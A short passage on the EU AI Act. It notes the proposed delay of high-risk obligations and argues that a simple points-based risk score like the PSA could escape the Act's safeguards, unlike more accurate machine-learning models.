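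These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this category until December 2, 2027 at the latest. A simple points table might fall outside the Act, because the law covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. A European court could then use a score like the PSA with fewer safeguards than it would need for a more accurate machine-learning model.
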